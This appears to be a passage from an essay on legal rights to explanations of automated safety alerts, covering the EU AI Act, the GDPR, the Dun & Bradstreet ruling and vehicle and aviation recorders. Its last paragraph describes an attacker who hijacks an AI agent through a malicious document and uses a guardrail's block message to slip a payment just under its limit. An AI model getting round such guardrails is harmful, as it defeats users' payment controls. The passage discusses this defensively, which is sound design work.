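The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and the names of the people who verified it.

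For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention thresholds, observed values or software versions. A supplier could argue that a log entry such as "16:05, alert, score 0.83" is enough, but an investigator could not find the other patient's prescription from that entry.

Article 13 covers what the supplier must tell the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The supplier's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known limitations. They must also describe its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which leaves room for systems that provide no such information.

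Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias. In the invented case, the doctor would struggle to interpret an alert correctly if it showed only a score, so Article 14 may give the hospital a better argument for a useful message than Article 13 does.

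These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates now depend on the kind of system:

| High-risk system | Articles 12 to 14 | Right to an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of emergency patients | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
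| Safety component in road traffic control or the supply of electricity, gas or water | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Medical device with no use listed in Annex III | From 2 August 2028, perhaps with limits | No |
| Car or aircraft | Not directly | No |
| Industrial machine | Not directly | No |

The European Commission has not yet decided how far Articles 12 to 14 will apply to medical devices. It must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it may then restrict how the articles apply to those products.

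For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves nearly everything to the laws on those products. The European Union expects these laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course" but has set no general deadline. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, but new safety requirements for AI in machines must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who has a right under Article 86?

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision that affects them on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

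The Article 86 right to an explanation covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as traffic control and power supply. Medical devices and vehicles are high-risk under Annex I, which does not bring them under Article 86. A medical device is covered only if its use is also listed in Annex III, as emergency triage is. Article 86 gives no right to an explanation to a driver whose car brakes for a shadow, or to a pedestrian the car hits.

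The woman in the invented case probably has no such right either, because Annex III doesn't list checks on prescriptions. She might have one if a public authority used the monitor to decide who was eligible for healthcare services, a use that Annex III lists.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus delayed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are in the delayed sections, so until December 2027 a deployer can argue that no system yet meets the description in Article 86. I think that argument is likely to succeed, though no court has settled it.

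Many older systems will still be exempt after that date, because the Act will apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, if a supplier sells one unit before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same model. Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for the systems they use.

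BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording doesn't guarantee that. A deployer could describe the system's role as "flagged the order for possible misuse" and the main element of the decision as "risk of misuse". Both descriptions would be true, but they wouldn't help the woman find the record that was wrong.

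### The €10 phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a stronger right than Article 86 of the AI Act, but in fewer cases. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR takes precedence, as AlgoSoc notes.

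In the leading case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reason, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna concluded that a company that had scored a woman had to give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

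In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty by saying that its system is complicated.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the prescription case, the explanation would be "Without the oxycodone prescription of 5 May, the monitor would not have raised an alert." The woman could object at once that she hadn't received that prescription.

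The phrase "actually applied" also comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. The judges added that if the real assessment differed from the equal weighting the company had described, the company must explain the difference. A plausible reason that did not affect the score would therefore breach the GDPR. But customers cannot run a replay test, so they depend on an authority or a court to find out whether the reason is true.

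The CJEU didn't decide which counterfactual a company must give, and left the Austrian court to determine what would be enough for the customer in that case. In the study by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, one loan refusal had six explanations. A lender in that position could give the least embarrassing one, such as the size of the loan, and leave out the one the applicant could most easily dispute.

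Most safety alerts fall outside the right because a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The woman could try the same argument, which would be stronger if records showed that the clinic's doctors cancelled nearly every order the monitor flagged. The argument would probably fail if the doctors overrode most of its alerts, as doctors do with many medication alerts.

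She can also make a simpler request, for a copy of the personal data that the organisation holds about her. The GDPR gives everyone this right, whether or not the organisation made an automated decision. According to the CJEU, the right is meant to let people check that their data is correct. The copy should include her score and might show the other patient's prescription in her file, but it would not show that this record had caused the alert.

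These rules may change. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What must a car or aircraft record?

UN Regulation No. 160 sets out what a car's event data recorder must store, including speed and braking in the five seconds before a crash. In the United States, 49 CFR Part 563 has similar requirements for cars that have a recorder, but it doesn't require carmakers to install one. Under both rules, a recorder normally saves its data when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least about 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds.

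Hard braking alone doesn't reach that limit. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² loses about 4 km/h in 0.15 seconds. If the car in the earlier example had braked that hard for the shadow of a bridge and hit nothing, the rules would not have required it to keep any record of the stop.

After a crash, the recorder would show how fast the car was going and when it braked. Even if it also stored the status of the emergency braking system, it would not contain the camera image, the object's class or the estimated distance. Investigators of the Tempe crash could follow the software's changing classifications only because Uber's test car had logged them, which these rules do not require production cars to do.

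UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars that can drive themselves in a lane to have a second recorder, which logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a time and, where appropriate, a reason, but the reasons are broad categories such as "planned event", "unplanned event" and "system failure". Unexpected roadworks and faded lane markings could both appear as an unplanned event. German law also requires automated cars to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system. That record helps a court establish who was driving, but not why the car gave up control.

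Aviation recorders come closer to explaining a warning. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight. The data required in the United States include the master warning, ground proximity warnings and collision-avoidance instructions, along with altitude, speed and control positions. A basic ground proximity warning compares the aircraft's height with its rate of descent, so an investigator who knows the rule can recompute it from the recorded values.

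That would not work for a learned monitor that watches the runway through a camera, because the standard lists of flight data do not include its images or detections. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started to address this in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with the right detail and at the right time. The paper separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operations from those that developers and investigators need, and it asks applicants to record data for investigators.

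EASA's paper is guidance for companies seeking approval for early applications, so it doesn't bind every operator. Its approach still suits alerts better than Article 12's because it starts with who needs the information and when.

### One alert, three explanations

For the cancelled prescription, a well-designed system would give each person something different:

| Person | When | What they receive |
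|---|---|---|
| Investigator | On request, for as long as the records last | The order; every input with its source and time; missing values; the score, limit and model version; the message on the screen; the doctor's response; a copy of the monitor to replay the case |
| Doctor | At 16:05, before she decides | "Possible misuse. Main reason: oxycodone from another clinic on 5 May. Matched by name only. Confirm with the patient." The score, the limit and the monitor's error rate are one click away. |
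| Patient | When the doctor cancels the order, and in writing if she asks | Software flagged the order and the doctor cancelled it. The software used her prescription records. Without an entry from another clinic on 5 May, it would not have raised an alert. She can dispute the entry with a named person, who can reopen the decision. |

The most useful words in the doctor's message are "matched by name only". They describe how the monitor obtained the fact, and no attribution or counterfactual explanation would include them. The supplier can include these words only if it stores the source of each record.

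The law guarantees only some of what this table lists. If the monitor counts as a high-risk medical device, the investigator can expect a log starting in August 2028, though it may not include every input. The doctor can expect instructions and a system she can override. The patient can obtain her data now, but she can demand the reason only if a court accepts that the score effectively determined the decision. A hospital that wants patients to catch errors like this one has to offer more than the law requires.

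### What can a supplier keep secret?

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from having to tell the customer more. Austrian law supported the company, because the law generally denied access to information that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide every such case in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

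This seems to work well for most alerts, because a useful explanation rarely needs to include the secret part. The woman has no use for the monitor's weights, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from the entry of 5 May. An authority can examine the weights if it suspects the stated reason is false.

The right to an explanation can take years to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give a customer the information she was owed, and the CJEU didn't rule until February 2025, more than five years later. A patient in pain needs an answer much sooner. Hospitals can better address this when they buy a monitor, by specifying in the contract what the supplier must disclose to doctors, patients and investigators.

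Some regulators can now demand explanations from companies. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order these companies to explain their systems, provide access to them, and preserve data and documents. If a company refuses to comply, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers could cover a guardrail that a model developer builds into its own AI agent. They would cover the prescription monitor only if its maker also developed the model it runs on.

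### Other people's data

The most helpful explanation for the woman would be that a patient with her name received oxycodone on 5 May, but if the clinic told her this, it would disclose that patient's treatment. The CJEU applies the same procedure to other people's personal data as to trade secrets, so an authority or a court can look at the full record and decide what to pass on.

The clinic can resolve a simple mix-up without going to court. It can tell the woman that the monitor used an entry from another clinic, ask whether she had been there, and correct the match without naming the drug. The conflict was harder to avoid in Vienna, because the expert's list had to include other customers' scores to show whether the company had applied its rule consistently.

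Longer records also increase the risk to privacy. A car that stored every image in which it detected an object would help investigators explain a false stop, but it would also collect images of people on the street. A carmaker could reduce this risk by keeping only the few seconds of images before each emergency braking. Those images would still show the bridge shadow that caused a false stop, but they would not help anyone investigate why a car failed to detect a pedestrian, because without an alert the car would not have saved any images.

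### Can people use an explanation to avoid detection?

Nobody gains by evading a potassium alert, so a hospital has no reason to hide its limit of 5.5 from doctors. But if patients learned that the prescription monitor ignored prescriptions more than 30 days old, someone selling the tablets could wait until day 31 to avoid an alert. Counterfactual explanations are especially useful to people trying to evade a monitor.

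The clinic can reduce the risk by explaining the case and keeping the general rule confidential. The woman needs to know about the entry of 5 May, but not the limit of 0.70 or how the score treats other combinations of records. This fits the CJEU's ruling, which doesn't require a company to disclose its full algorithm. However, someone who makes many requests and compares the explanations can still work out much of the rule.

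Lawmakers can restrict the rights further. Article 86 allows exceptions in EU or national law, and the GDPR permits restrictions that are necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. I think a supplier who wants to withhold a reason on these grounds should have to show that people could really use it to cause harm. Otherwise suppliers could withhold any reason by claiming that people might game the system, which would harm honest patients whose records are wrong.

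The same conflict arises with guardrails for AI agents. Telling a blocked agent the reason can help it find a safe alternative, but if an attacker has taken control of the agent through a malicious document, the attacker can learn from a message such as "blocked: amount over $500" to send $499. The operator can give the agent a general reason, such as "this payment needs the user's approval", and show the amount and the limit only in the log and in the message to the user.
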